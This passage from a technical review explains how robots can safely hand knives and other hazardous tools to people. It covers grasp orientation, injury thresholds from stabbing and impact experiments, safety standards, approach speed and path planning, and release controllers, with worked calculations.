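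People had to adjust their hold on the object in 21% of handovers with the task-oriented grasp, compared with 71% with the stability-only grasp. The task-oriented grasp also shortened the task for every object except the bottle, and most participants preferred it with all five objects. The table shows what was wrong with the stability-only grasp for each object and gives the p-value for the difference in task time.

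| Object | Did the hand cover the working grip? | Did the object face the wrong way? | Difference in task time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mustard bottle | No | Yes | p = 0.223 |
| Screwdriver | Partly | No | p = 0.028 |
| Drill | No | Yes | p = 0.022 |
| Mug | Yes | No | p = 0.002 |
| Scissors | Partly | Yes | p = 0.001 |

The drill and the mug show that a robot has to get both the grip and the orientation right. The robot left the drill's handle completely free but turned it the wrong way, and people could use the drill without adjusting it in only 7% of handovers, compared with 53% with the task-oriented grasp. The mug was the right way up, but the robot's hand covered its handle, and people had to adjust it in over 90% of handovers. The way the robot handed over the object mattered least for the bottle, presumably because people can hold a bottle from almost any side.

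The most worrying result for sharp objects is that people reached for the object just as quickly whichever grasp the robot used. Ortenzi and colleagues conclude that receivers in a hurry take whatever hold they can get and correct it afterwards. Correcting the hold on a bottle takes a second or so, but someone who takes a knife this way could grab the blade first.

Whether people would grab a real blade that way is unclear. The scissors were plastic, the participants had been told to hurry, and most people would probably hesitate at a steel edge. In earlier studies of reaching, Aleotti and colleagues found that people took an object sooner when its handle faced them, but another experiment by Cakmak and colleagues found no such effect. Ortenzi and colleagues point out that Cakmak's participants were also under time pressure and Aleotti's were not, which may explain the difference. If so,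 presenting the handle first matters most when the receiver is rushing, because they may not stop to look.

The experimenters selected the considerate grasps themselves and put each object into the robot's hand behind a curtain, so the experiment does not show that a robot can make these choices by itself.

### A hot mug and a soldering iron

A hot mug poses the same conflict as a knife, but a heat-resistant gripper can hold it by the body. The mug has to stay level, so turning its handle toward the receiver fully determines its orientation, whereas a robot holding a knife level still has to choose its roll.

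The robot has to grip the mug by its sides because the handle is in front, so the mug can swivel between the fingers when the receiver starts to lift it by the handle. If the receiver lifts with 5 N at a point 6 cm from the mug's centre, the torque is 0.30 N·m. By the friction formula used for the knife, the fingers have to squeeze with about 45 N to resist that torque, and probably more in practice because flat pads touch little of a curved wall. If the mug slips, lifting the handle tips the drink toward the robot, while pressing down on it tips the drink toward the receiver.

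A gripper that can't open wide enough to hold a mug by its body may hold it by the rim, with one finger inside. This grasp could be stable, but it puts a finger in the drink. Chan shows a robot doing this as an example of an improper handover.

A soldering iron is long and thin like the knife, but its metal shaft is equally hot all the way round, so roll makes little difference unless the cable gets in the way. The shaft can reach several hundred degrees, which would ruin the rubber pads on an ordinary gripper, so the robot can't hold the iron by its dangerous end as it can a knife.

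The robot and the receiver may have to hold the handle at the same time. People hold a soldering iron like a pencil, near the front of the handle, so the robot could hold the back end from above and point the hot tip down at the bench. The receiver could then take the front of the handle from the side and start work. This breaks the rule that the handle should point toward the receiver, but it suits the tool better. It also brings the receiver's fingers close to the hot shaft, so putting the iron in its stand would usually be safer.

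A robot could hold a knife by the last 3 cm of its 12 cm handle, with the blade hanging down. The knife's weight would then exert almost no torque on the grip, and the receiver would have 9 cm of handle to hold, about the width of an adult palm. But the receiver's hand would be between the gripper and the blade, and if it slipped down, it would land on the cutting edge.

### Known parts, a known task and a known place

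Ortenzi and colleagues note in their review that some earlier robots were given information about the appropriate parts of each object in advance. The part-based method depends on this information. Averaging needs recordings of the same object or one the robot can recognise as similar. Chan points out that shape is an unreliable guide to similarity, using the example of a plate and a flying disc. Later systems try to avoid needing such data in advance by predicting contact maps or asking a language model which part is the handle.

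The right way to present an object also depends on what the person will do with it, which a label on the handle doesn't indicate. In the 2020 experiment, the researchers knew the task in advance and chose the grasp to suit it. A robot that doesn't know the task can still reasonably offer the handle of a knife, because that is also safer. The soldering iron has no such default, because the best hold depends on whether the person will solder with it or put it away.

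The condition a = d requires the robot to know where the receiver is. If the receiver walks a quarter of the way around the robot and the knife stays still, the handle no longer faces them and the blade lies across their path.

In *Fast and Comfortable Interactive Robot-to-Human Object Handover*, Meng, Zhang and Lam tested a robot that follows the receiver's hand. It predicts how a person would hold the object, then chooses a gripper position that avoids the predicted hand. In 30 trials with scissors, it succeeded every time while the hand stayed still, in 96% of trials after the hand had moved once and in 86% after it had moved twice. With a mug, success fell from 100% to 76%. Some failures occurred because the arm blocked the camera's view of the hand, so the robot couldn't stop when the hand moved. Meng and colleagues report that none of the failures harmed anyone, but one person did all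 the trials. The robot also needed the object's exact shape and starting position.

A robot may need to know how well the receiver can move their arm, as well as where their hand is. *Affordance-aware handovers with human arm mobility constraints* (Ardón, 2021) reports that people's preferences vary with their arm mobility, and notes that earlier findings came only from people without arm impairments. A receiver who can't turn their wrist may be unable to take a handle that points straight at them.

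## How badly can a blade in a gripper injure someone, and how should the robot approach?

Many robots that work beside people limit how hard they can push or hit, so an arm that bumps a cook's hand with its smooth casing may do no harm. If the same arm were holding a knife, it could put the blade through the hand at the same speed. How fast a robot should carry the knife, how near it should stop and which path it should take therefore depend on how blades injure people.

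### Why limiting force is not enough

Pressure is force divided by the area it acts on. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), limits both force and pressure for robots that may touch people. A robot clamping the back of someone's hand may apply up to 140 N of force and about 2 N/mm² of pressure. A flat pad of one square centimetre pressing with the full 140 N produces 1.4 N/mm², which is within both limits.

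The tip of a knife might touch the skin over only 0.1 mm². The pressure limit would then allow a force of

2 N/mm² × 0.1 mm² = 0.2 N

A knife tip with an area of 0.1 mm² reaches the pressure limit of 2 N/mm² at a force of only 0.2 N, about a tenth of the weight of the 0.2 kg knife in the earlier example. If the robot pressed the tip into the hand with 140 N, the pressure would be 1,400 N/mm², or 700 times the limit. An engineer who checked only the force would miss the excess pressure.

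Even 0.2 N is only a rough guide, because the limit doesn't come from tests with knives. The limits mark the onset of pain or slight injury. *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, from DGUV, the association of Germany's statutory accident insurers, describes how researchers in Mainz mapped people's pain thresholds with a small plunger. The threshold also depends on the size and shape of the contact area, according to the association's later research report, DGUV (2019), so a value measured with a plunger may not hold for a point hundreds of times smaller.

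Blades also cut more easily when they slide. A cook who pushes a knife straight down on a ripe tomato tends to squash it, but drawing the knife across the skin cuts it with very little pressure. A simple model explains why. Suppose that each square millimetre of cut takes a fixed amount of energy R, that friction is negligible, and that the blade pushes in the direction it moves. If a length w of the edge is in contact, and the blade slides ξ millimetres along its edge for every millimetre it sinks, the force pressing it into the tissue is

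F = Rw / (1 + ξ²)

A blade that slides three millimetres for every millimetre it sinks needs a tenth of the pressing force of a blade that goes straight in. The total force, including the part along the edge, falls to about a third. Real skin stretches and doesn't follow this model exactly, but the model shows how a knife brushing along a forearm could cut it while the robot's sensors register only a light touch.

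### Stabbing tests with a robot arm

Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues (2011), in *Experimental Safety Study on Soft-tissue Injury in Robotics*, measured the injuries a robot can cause with sharp tools. The team had presented its first results in 2010, and a news report from that year, *Researchers study knife-wielding robots (w/ Video)*, describes the robot as a 14 kg arm from the German Aerospace Center with a reach of 1.1 metres and torque sensors in every joint. The researchers fitted it with a scalpel, a kitchen knife, a steak knife, scissors and a screwdriver. They glued the tools into rigid mountings so that nothing would give way and soften the impact.

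The arm first drove the kitchen knife into a block of silicone at 25 cm/s, aiming for a point 8 cm deep. ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, recommended that speed at the time for robots working with people. When the robot did not react to the collision, the knife went in 35 mm and the force reached 220 N. The arm stopped there only because a low-level mechanism that protects the robot itself activated, according to Live Science's *Knife-Wielding Robots Could Soon Invade the Kitchen*. A wound that deep could reach the heart through the chest.

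The arm's momentum explains very little of that depth. If the part of the arm behind the knife acts like a 3.5 kg mass, its kinetic energy at 25 cm/s is

½ × 3.5 kg × (0.25 m/s)² = 0.11 J

If the force rose steadily to 220 N over the 35 mm, pushing the knife in took about 3.9 J, about 35 times as much. The motors supplied the rest because they were still driving the knife toward the target. A slow robot can therefore stab someone deeply if it keeps pushing.

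The researchers then turned on collision detection. The software monitors the torques in the arm's joints, and when they change in a way that indicates a collision, it stops the arm and can let it go slack. Live Science reports that this reduced the knife's penetration to less than a quarter of an inch (about 6 mm). In some other tests, it prevented any visible injury.

Collision detection helps more against stabs than against blunt impacts, which are less dangerous. A blade takes time to sink into soft tissue, which gives the robot some time to react. At 25 cm/s, it needs at least 0.14 seconds to reach a depth of 35 mm. A blunt impact against something hard, such as a skull, is over too quickly for the controller to soften it, although the team judged that blunt impacts at up to 2 m/s usually pose little risk to life.

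The arm also stabbed and cut a leg of pork. Without the safety system, some of the wounds were deep enough to kill a person. The system made cuts shallower and sometimes prevented them. Haddadin then held out his own arm and let the robot strike at it with the system on. Only the fastest stab, at about 75 cm/s, scratched his skin.

That result is encouraging, but it comes from one person, who had designed the system and knew what would happen. His arm was also in the air above a table, so it could move away from the knife, which a hand resting on a chopping board cannot do.

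Collision detection has another weakness in a kitchen, because the robot can't distinguish a tomato from a finger using torque sensors. This matters less when the robot is only carrying the knife, because the blade shouldn't touch anything and the software can treat any unexpected force as a collision. But the receiver pushes and pulls on the knife when taking it, so at the end of the approach the robot has to distinguish a normal handover from an accident.

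### How little energy breaks the skin

Haddadin's experiments showed how deep a knife could go but did not produce a limit that a robot's controller could enforce. Kirschner, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database*, tried to find such a limit for the hand, based on energy instead of force. Engineers can calculate a robot's kinetic energy from its speed and effective mass, the mass a person would feel at the point of contact. The force of a collision is harder to predict because it depends on details of the contact.

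The researchers used pigs' front paws in place of human hands, with the dew claws standing in for fingers. They tied each specimen to one pendulum and hit it with another, which represented the robot. The striking pendulum had an effective mass of roughly 1.4 to 9.5 kg and moved at 1.0, 1.5 or 2.0 m/s. It carried an aluminium wedge, edge or 1.6 mm thick sheet. The team ran 1,080 collisions at angles of 45° and 70°, and compared them with earlier experiments in which the same shapes hit the tissue squarely.

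The 70° collisions, which were closer to perpendicular, caused cuts, abrasions or tendon injuries in 19% of cases, compared with 11% for the 45° collisions. The next table gives the energy below which open skin injuries were rare. Each range covers the three shapes.

| Type of contact | Energy threshold |
|---|---|
| Square hit, hand cannot move away | 0.05 to 0.09 J |
| Square hit, arm free to swing back | 0.15 to 0.91 J |
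| Glancing hit, arm free to swing back | 0.78 to 2.68 J |

These energies are small. The 0.2 kg knife gains 0.05 J by falling 2.5 cm. The table also helps explain why Haddadin was only scratched, because a hand that can't swing back is injured much more easily than one that can.

Collisions below these thresholds can still injure someone, because each threshold is set at the 5th percentile of the energies that caused an injury. The edge still cut at the lowest energies tested, and Kirschner and colleagues say that its threshold needs checking with gentler collisions. They also expect human skin to be no tougher than the pigs'.

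The shapes in this experiment were unsharpened, so the result for glancing hits doesn't contradict the point about sliding blades. A blunt edge injures mainly by crushing and tearing, and a glancing blow spreads its energy along the skin, whereas a sharp edge can cut as it slides. Kirschner and colleagues warn that their thresholds apply only to comparable contact surfaces, and they put sharpened, knife-like shapes in a separate category. Letting a robot carry a chef's knife faster because glancing hits were mild in this experiment would be a serious mistake.

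### What the safety standards require

Part 2 of the new ISO 10218, published in February 2025, includes the contact limits from ISO/TS 15066. Kirschner and colleagues point out that these limits are based on data from blunt impacts, which do not apply to edges and points. The standard therefore covers contact with a robot's casing fairly well but has no tested limit for a knife.

These rules still allow a robot to handle sharp objects, but the company that installs it has to assess the risks of the whole application. Sirris, a Belgian research centre for industry, says the assessment must include the gripper, the workpiece and the process. Guidance from DGUV applies the force and pressure limits to contact with the tool or workpiece as well as with the robot. The knife in a handover is a workpiece, so an arm that is safe when empty can become unsafe when it picks one up.

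In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots introduces the 2016 specification and asks whether a force-limited robot handling a knife is an acceptable collaborative application. Given the pressure at a knife's tip, the answer for a bare blade should usually be no, unless something besides the force limit keeps the blade away from people. The knife could be sheathed, or the robot could put it down and withdraw its arm before the person reaches for it.

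ISO has also drafted a broader standard for contact with moving machine parts, *Safety of machinery*. It has a separate group for sliding contacts, which could be relevant to blades, but the smallest contact area it evaluates is 0.8 cm², 800 times the area of the knife tip in the earlier calculation.

A kitchen robot in a home would normally come under ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots. A two-legged humanoid may fall over when its motors stop, with the knife still in its hand, whereas a fixed arm usually stays where it is. In 2025, ISO was still drafting ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial robots that have to balance actively. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that key safety standards are not being adapted as fast as the technology develops. Before new standards can solve the problem with knives,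 somebody has to measure how sharpened blades injure people at the speeds robots use.

### The speed and distance people choose

People's comfort also matters in choosing how a robot should approach, and researchers have more direct evidence about comfort. In the experiment by Oechsner and colleagues, 48 people adjusted a robot's speed and stopping distance in a laboratory fitted out as a kitchen. The robot arm hung from a ceiling rail, and participants imagined that they were cooking and had asked the robot to bring them something.

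The researchers chose nine objects from the kitchen survey by Leusmann and colleagues, three from each third of the perceived danger index. They added three trials with an empty gripper and varied the order. In each trial, the participant first set two unlabelled sliders, one for speed (44 to 76 cm/s) and one for stopping distance (120 cm to zero, with zero roughly at the participant's breastbone). The robot then approached in a straight line from 180 cm away, at about chest height. The participant repeated the approach with new settings until it felt comfortable.

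The preference for slower, more distant approaches with the three sharp objects was statistically significant. The researchers fitted a straight line to each relationship:

speed = 73.3 − 0.105 × PDI cm/s

distance = 15.2 + 0.144 × PDI cm

For a sponge, with a PDI of 7.4, the formulas give

speed = 73.3 − 0.105 × 7.4 ≈ 73 cm/s

distance = 15.2 + 0.144 × 7.4 ≈ 16 cm

For a chef's knife, with a PDI of 70.8, they give

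speed = 73.3 − 0.105 × 70.8 ≈ 66 cm/s

distance = 15.2 + 0.144 × 70.8 ≈ 25 cm

The table shows the results for all nine objects.

| Object | PDI | Speed from formula (cm/s) | Distance from formula (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponge | 7.4 | 73 | 16 |
| Measuring cup | 13.8 | 72 | 17 |
| Funnel | 18.4 | 71 | 18 |
| Coffee cup | 34.7 | 70 | 20 |
| Plate | 36.7 | 69 | 20 |
| Bottle | 39.3 | 69 | 21 |
| Scissors | 67.2 | 66 | 25 |
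| Carving fork | 68.3 | 66 | 25 |
| Chef's knife | 70.8 | 66 | 25 |

Oechsner and colleagues suggest that robots could use the formulas for all 153 objects in the survey, which goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The nine objects in the experiment fall into three clusters, with none between a bottle at 39.3 and scissors at 67.2, so we can't tell whether preferences change gradually in between. For distance, the middle group did not differ significantly from the harmless one. A robot that stopped farther away with anything sharp might fit people's preferences about as well as one that used the formulas.

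The lines explain 83% of the variation in speed and 77% in distance, but people agreed with each other much less than one would expect from those figures. Kendall's W, which measures how similarly people rank things from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), was 0.31 for speed and 0.20 for distance. The formulas are therefore better as a starting point that a household can adjust than as a prediction of what a particular cook will want.

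The index also measures fear of an object for any reason, so the formulas would make a robot approach more slowly with a matchbox than with a chef's knife. The formulas also don't work for an empty gripper, which people kept slightly farther away than the harmless objects. Several participants said the open gripper looked as if it might choke them.

Local safety rules capped the robot at 76 cm/s, which probably affected the speeds people chose, since they set it close to that for harmless objects. With a higher cap, they might have chosen faster approaches for the sponge, which would have widened the gap between it and the knife. Comfortable speeds evidently also depend a good deal on the setting and the method. In a pilot study with an empty gripper, people on average found speeds above 66 cm/s too fast, yet the formula gives that same speed for a knife. Oechsner and colleagues also describe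 an assembly experiment in which people preferred 34 cm/s to both 18 and 51 cm/s.

Because the handles always faced the participants, the experiment doesn't show how much more space people would want with the blade facing them. Participants may also have accepted a closer or faster approach because they only pressed a button and never put their fingers near the blade. They gave the robot their full attention and its path was always the same, neither of which is likely in a busy kitchen.

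### A preferred speed is not a safe speed

The participants were choosing what felt comfortable, and they had no way of knowing what would happen if the robot failed to stop. If the arm again acts like a 3.5 kg mass, its kinetic energy at 66 cm/s is

½ × 3.5 kg × (0.66 m/s)² = 0.76 J

This is about five times the lowest threshold that Kirschner and colleagues found for a square hit on a free hand, and 15 times the lowest for a hand that can't move away. The same arm would have to move no faster than about 30 cm/s to stay below the first threshold and about 17 cm/s to stay below the second. Participants could not choose a speed that met either limit, because the slowest setting was 44 cm/s. A sharpened knife would presumably need an even lower speed.

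The formula barely changes the danger. Slowing from the sponge's 73 cm/s to the knife's 66 cm/s reduces the kinetic energy by less than a fifth. An object with the highest possible PDI of 100 would still arrive at about 63 cm/s. The slightly slower approach may reassure people, but a safety engineer should calculate the maximum speed separately and let the robot adjust its speed to people's preferences only below that limit.

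In speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows or stops when someone comes too near. Suppose a cook's hand moves toward the blade at 1.5 m/s while the robot approaches at 0.66 m/s, and the robot needs 0.1 seconds to detect the hand and another 0.2 seconds to brake at a constant rate. Before the robot stops, the hand covers 45 cm and the robot about 13 cm, so the robot would have to start reacting when the hand was 58 cm from the blade. That is more than twice the 25 cm that people preferred. A direct handover requires the hand and the robot to come closer than 58 cm, so the robot has to slow down well before the end and keep the blade on its own side.

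Even a stationary knife can injure someone who reaches quickly and hits the edge, because their moving hand supplies the energy. A hand with an effective mass of 0.6 kg, the value in ISO's body model, has about 0.68 J of kinetic energy at 1.5 m/s. Slowing the robot reduces only the energy the robot contributes, so it can't make up for a badly placed blade.

### The path of the blade

A robot can bring the blade dangerously close to the cook during a handover even if it ends with the handle facing them. Suppose the knife lies on the counter with its tip toward the cook. The robot grips the blade 2 cm from the handle, carries it to a point 25 cm from the cook's chest and only then turns it round. The tip is 18 cm from the gripper, so it starts the turn 7 cm from the cook and swings through a half-circle to the robot's side. If the cook is already reaching for the handle, their forearm may be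 in the blade's path.

Gripping near the handle lets the robot squeeze less hard, but it makes this worse because it leaves 18 cm of blade to swing, compared with 10 cm for a grip at the middle of the blade.

A speed limit on the gripper wouldn't help either. If the robot turns the knife through half a circle in one second, the tip travels at an average of

π × 18 cm / 1 s ≈ 57 cm/s

while the gripper stays in the same place. The controller has to calculate the speed of the tip itself, which depends on how the robot is holding the knife.

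The obvious remedy is to turn the knife while the robot is still far from the cook and then approach with the handle in front. The robot in Oechsner's experiment approached this way, with its blades trailing behind the gripper. If the cook doesn't take the knife, the robot should back straight out before it turns. But when the robot turns the knife early, a cook who sees the handle coming may reach for it while the robot is still moving quickly. Ortenzi and colleagues note that people interpret an extended arm, with the free part of the object toward them, as an offer.

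Motion planners differ in how they treat the rest of the path. A basic planner looks for any collision-free path, so it may accept one that takes the blade within a centimetre of a wrist. If nobody has added the knife to its model of the robot, it may even accept a path on which the blade hits something. A human-aware planner also accounts for the person, typically by penalizing positions that are close to them or out of their sight. It then searches for the path with the lowest total penalty.

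A simple cost of this kind is

J = ∫ (1 + α/d) ds

where s is the distance travelled, d is the shortest distance between the blade and the person, and α determines how strongly the planner avoids being close. Suppose that a direct path is 100 cm long and passes 10 cm from the cook's forearm for 20 cm of the way, staying 50 cm away otherwise. A detour of 140 cm stays 50 cm away throughout. With α set to 20 cm, the direct path costs 172 and the detour 196, so the planner takes the knife past the forearm. With α set to 100 cm, the costs are 460 and 420, and it takes the detour.

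The planner can therefore choose a dangerous path because it is shorter, depending on a number that an engineer picked. A minimum-distance constraint would rule out the close path whatever its length. In both cases, the robot has to measure d from the blade. If it measures from the gripper, an apparent clearance of 25 cm may really be only 7 cm.

A detour can also make people less comfortable. Oechsner and colleagues kept the robot's path constant because unpredictable movement makes people uneasy, and they suspect this predictability helped people tolerate high speeds. They also describe an experiment in which people found a robot's approach more stressful at 100 cm/s than at 50 cm/s, particularly when it came from the side. A robot that curves around the cook's arm and arrives from the side may need to move more slowly than one coming straight from the front, even if it keeps the blade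 farther away.

The cook will also move while the robot approaches, so a path that was clear when the robot planned it can run into the cook's arm a second later, for instance when they reach for the salt. The robot has to keep tracking the cook and replanning, and it has to slow down when its own arm blocks the camera's view of them.

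## When should the robot let go?

Once the robot has stopped with the handle facing the cook, it can still let go too early or too late. Ortenzi and colleagues describe both errors for objects in general, and a blade makes both worse.

After an early release, a 0.2 kg knife that falls one metre to the floor lands with an energy of

0.2 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 1 m ≈ 2.0 J

This is more than 20 times the highest threshold that Kirschner and colleagues found for a square hit on a hand that can't move away, and they tested unsharpened shapes. A foot on the floor can't move away either. The cook may also try to catch the knife, which puts a hand under the edge.

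When the robot lets go late, the cook pulls harder and harder, and then nothing resists the pull. Suppose that the cook takes 0.1 seconds to stop pulling, and that the hand and knife together act like a 0.8 kg mass. After a pull of 10 N, the knife reaches

10 N / 0.8 kg × 0.1 s = 1.25 m/s

and travels about 6 cm before the cook reacts. After a pull of 1 N, it reaches only 0.125 m/s and travels about 6 mm. The arm's own mass would reduce both figures. With the handle in front, the tip trails behind the cook's hand, so the people most at risk are a bystander and a cook whose other hand is near the blade. These are calculations, not measurements of real knives.

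A late release may also distract the receiver. Ortenzi and colleagues cite an experiment in which a deliberate delay made people pay more attention to the robot's head. Someone pulling on a knife should be looking at the knife instead.

### How people let go

In *Grip forces and load forces in handovers*, Chan, Parker and colleagues (2012) had 18 people pass weighted objects to each other in pairs while sensors measured grip force and load force. As the receiver took more of the weight, the giver squeezed less. Ortenzi and colleagues describe the relationship as linear, except when either person is carrying very little of the load.

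Givers also kept a light hold for a moment after the receiver had taken the whole weight. The receiver therefore had to pull with an average of 2.4% more force than the object's weight, according to Pan, Croft and Niemeyer in *Exploration of Geometry and Forces Occurring within Human-to-Robot Handovers*. For the 0.2 kg knife, the extra force would be about 0.05 N, which the cook would hardly notice.

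People hold on much longer when the receiver is a robot. Pan and colleagues had 22 people hand a 250 g baton to a robot arm, and the arm's pull peaked at an average of 5.48 N, more than twice the baton's weight. The researchers suggest that people didn't trust the robot to hold the baton. The robot also added to the force by pulling back at a set speed, and the force fell as people got used to it. If caution makes givers hold on, they might also release a knife later than a baton, but Chan's and Pan's experiments don't test this.

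### A grip that follows the load

Chan (2012), in *A human-inspired controller for robot-human object handovers*, turned this pattern into a controller for the PR2, a research robot made by Willow Garage. The controller reduces the robot's grip force linearly as the load force falls. A simple version of the law is

F = kL + c

where F is the squeeze, L is the load the robot still carries, k sets how firmly it grips for each newton of load, and c is the light hold that remains at the end. Chan compared several tunings in a user study and found that the controller made handovers more efficient and intuitive than existing controllers did.

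For the knife, k depends on friction. A two-finger gripper has two contact surfaces, so with a friction coefficient μ of 0.3, a plausible value for a slightly greasy blade, the squeeze needed to stop the knife from sliding is

F = L / 2μ = 1.96 N / (2 × 0.3) ≈ 3.3 N

The robot needs a margin above this minimum. The table shows what happens with a 50% margin as the cook takes over the weight. The last column gives the horizontal pull that would slide the knife out of the gripper.

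| Share of weight still on the robot | Minimum squeeze | Squeeze with 50% margin | Level pull that frees the knife |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.3 N | 4.9 N | 2.2 N |
| 75% | 2.5 N | 3.7 N | 1.6 N |
| 50% | 1.6 N | 2.5 N | 1.1 N |
| 25% | 0.8 N | 1.2 N | 0.5 N |
| 0% | 0 N | 0 N | 0 N |

The knife gets easier and easier to pull free, so the cook never has to pull hard. If the robot kept a final hold c of 0.5 N throughout, the cook would have to pull 0.3 N harder to take the knife at the end.

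These figures cover only sliding. A robot that grips the middle of the blade has to squeeze much harder to keep the knife from rotating, so it needs to loosen its grip when the cook pulls. But a level pull leaves the knife's weight on the robot, so a controller that responds only to that weight would not loosen its grip.

In *A Human-Inspired Controller for Fluid Human-Robot Handovers* (2016), Medina, Duvallet and colleagues found evidence that people handing over an object respond to both the share of its weight they still carry and the push or pull along the direction of the handover. They recorded 25 handovers of a 0.56 kg object with a force sensor in its middle, while a glove with pressure patches measured the giver's grip. The giver's grip force fell almost linearly with their share of the weight. In a statistical test of which signals helped to predict grip force, the weight share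 and the push or pull were the two strongest.

Their robot had a humanoid hand and a force sensor at the wrist. It estimated its share of the weight as

α = (upward force the robot supplies to the object) / (object's weight)

after subtracting the forces caused by movement, and it adjusted both its grip and its arm position as α fell from 1 to 0. The researchers compared this with a robot that held on firmly until α dropped below 0.2 and then opened its hand completely. The gradual release produced smaller forces between robot and person and a faster transfer. However, one person did all the trials, with only four handovers of a water bottle for each controller.

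A load-following controller can also loosen its grip at the wrong moment. If the cook's arm bumps the knife from below with 1 N, the load on the robot falls from 1.96 N to 0.96 N. With a 50% margin, the robot relaxes its squeeze to 2.4 N, which can support only 1.4 N. When the bump ends, the full weight returns and the knife slides out unless the gripper tightens again quickly.

### Fixed thresholds and people who don't pull

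Many robots use a simpler rule, holding the object firmly and opening the gripper once a force exceeds a threshold. In *Natural Robot-Human Handover Combining Force and Tactile Sensors*, Hendrich, Bistry and colleagues tried several thresholds in informal tests with three to five people each. A 2 N threshold was acceptable for a 70 g box, but with a 20 g wooden cube one person felt the robot was unwilling to give it up. A 0.5 N threshold was comfortable for a pen, but with an 800 g steel disc people wanted the gripper to hold on longer.

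The researchers then set the threshold to the object's weight plus 1 N, which people found comfortable. For the knife, that would be about 3 N. But the rule depends on weighing the object correctly. In an earlier trial, the robot weighed an object while the person was still touching it, got the wrong value, and immediately opened its gripper, dropping the object.

Later work has used larger collections of human handovers to decide when the robot should let go. For *A Multimodal Data Set of Human Handovers with Design Implications*, Khanna, Björkman and Smith (2023) recorded 8,672 handovers by 26 people and used them to build a release strategy that they report improved a robot's handovers. In *Impact of Object Weight in Handovers* (2025), the same researchers developed a release strategy that adapts to the object's weight.

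A threshold also assumes that people will pull. Han and Yanco (2019), in *The Effects of Proactive Release Behaviors During Human-Robot Handovers*, compared three rules with 36 participants, each of whom tried all three:

- Rigid release waited until the robot's arm was fully extended and then opened when the force passed a threshold.
- Passive release used the same threshold but could open while the arm was only partly extended.
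- Proactive release could also open early, but it looked for a pattern of change in the force signal instead of a fixed level. It averaged the signal over 90 short windows and opened when 35% of them were decreasing.

Release took 1.3 seconds with the rigid rule, 1.2 seconds with the passive rule and 0.5 seconds with the proactive rule. Since the first two differed by only 0.1 seconds, most of the improvement must have come from recognising the pattern rather than from allowing release before the arm was fully extended. The proactive time is close to the 0.3 to 0.5 seconds that Medina and colleagues cite for transfers between people, although the studies may not have timed exactly the same interval.

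Of the 29 participants who named a single favourite, 20 chose proactive release. They found it significantly more fluent and the object easier to take, but discomfort did not detectably differ. Han and Yanco explain that people don't need to pull with this rule, because they "simply hold or touch" the object. That is convenient with a harmless object, but a robot that releases a knife at a touch could easily drop it.

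Waiting for a pull can also fail, because some people barely pull. *How do Humans take an Object from a Robot* (2025) reports that some people pulled the object out within three seconds, while others pulled cautiously as they worked out how to make the robot let go. A third group held the object with little or no pull, and some of them told the robot to release it. The robot opened its gripper for this group only because a timer ran out 10 seconds after it had asked them to take the object.

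People are probably more likely to hesitate with a knife, so a robot that waits for a firm pull would reach its time limit more often. At that point, it should open its gripper only if it has other evidence that the person is holding the handle, and otherwise put the knife down.

### Telling a grasp from a bump

Ortenzi and colleagues describe two earlier approaches to this problem. One used touch sensors in a robot hand to build statistical models of unwanted contact, so the robot could tighten its grip to compensate. The other used machine learning to classify contact as a pull, a push, an accidental collision or a hold. This lets a robot release the knife after a pull and keep hold of it after a collision.

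Deciding when to let go is harder while the robot is moving, because its own acceleration produces forces at the wrist. In *Enhancing Object Release Fluency in Robot to Human Handover* (Penzotti and Controzzi, 2025), a robot first moved the object about to estimate its mass and how that mass is distributed. It then calculated the forces due to its own motion and subtracted them from the sensor readings. While the person's hand was more than 50 cm away, the robot recorded the largest remaining force and torque in each direction. Once the hand came closer, the robot began to release the object if any remaining force or torque exceeded its recorded maximum by 50%.

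Fifteen people completed 180 handovers without a failure, which is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 1.7% at 95% confidence. More importantly, the researchers had asked participants to take the object, a prism weighing less than 100 g, before the arm stopped. The experiment shows that the robot recognised people who meant to take the object, but not that it would ignore someone who bumped it. Near the hand, any unexpected force could trigger a release.

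Penzotti and Controzzi also tested a robot that opens its hand faster when the receiver reaches faster. Controzzi, Singh and colleagues (2018) found that human givers do this, in *Humans adjust their grip force when passing an object*. The method worked reliably on the robot but did no better than a release that was always fast. Copying people might even be a mistake when the object is a knife, because the person who reaches fastest may also be the least careful.

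A robot can get clearer information by moving the object slightly and measuring how the hand resists, as Li, Shao and Hsu's robot does in *Active Contact Sensing for Robust Robot-to-Human Object Handover* (2026). A hand touching a knife from below resists when the robot moves the knife down but exerts no force when the robot moves it up. A hand wrapped around the handle resists both movements. The two kinds of contact can produce the same reading if the robot only moves the knife down.

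The robot represents the contact with two numbers:

f = −a·u when the robot moves up, and f = −b·u when it moves down

Here u is the vertical speed the robot is trying to reach (positive upward), f is the vertical force from the hand, and a and b measure how strongly the hand resists each movement. The robot estimates a and b from the last second of data, along with how uncertain each estimate is. It then chooses the next small movement, within 2 cm up or down, partly by how much that movement is expected to reduce the uncertainty.

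The robot opens its gripper only when it estimates with 99% confidence that the person's hand could support half the object's weight and push with at least 0.5 N both up and down. For the 0.2 kg knife, the hand must be able to push with at least 0.98 N up and 0.5 N down.

Li and colleagues tested the method with 12 people and 30 rigid household objects. The robot made 120 handovers with each of three release rules. The participants wore blindfolds so that they couldn't compensate for the robot's mistakes. Three experts watched the videos without knowing which rule the robot was using, and judged whether the person had a firm grasp when the robot let go. The table also shows how participants rated each rule's usability and workload, both from 0 to 100.

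| Release rule | Firm grasp at release | Usability (higher is better) | Workload (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing movements | 97.5% | 63.5 | 34.6 |
| Any force above 1 N | 67.5% | 67.9 | 28.9 |
| Person supports 80% of the weight (at least 0.5 N) | 65.0% | 56.5 | 39.3 |

The probing method failed in 3 of the 120 handovers, compared with 39 and 42 for the two threshold rules. The 1 N rule usually failed because the robot let go as soon as someone touched the object. Under the weight rule, the robot dropped light objects too early and sometimes didn't release heavy ones, because people held them without lifting. A kitchen knife is fairly light, so under this rule the robot seems more likely to drop it too early than to fail to release it.

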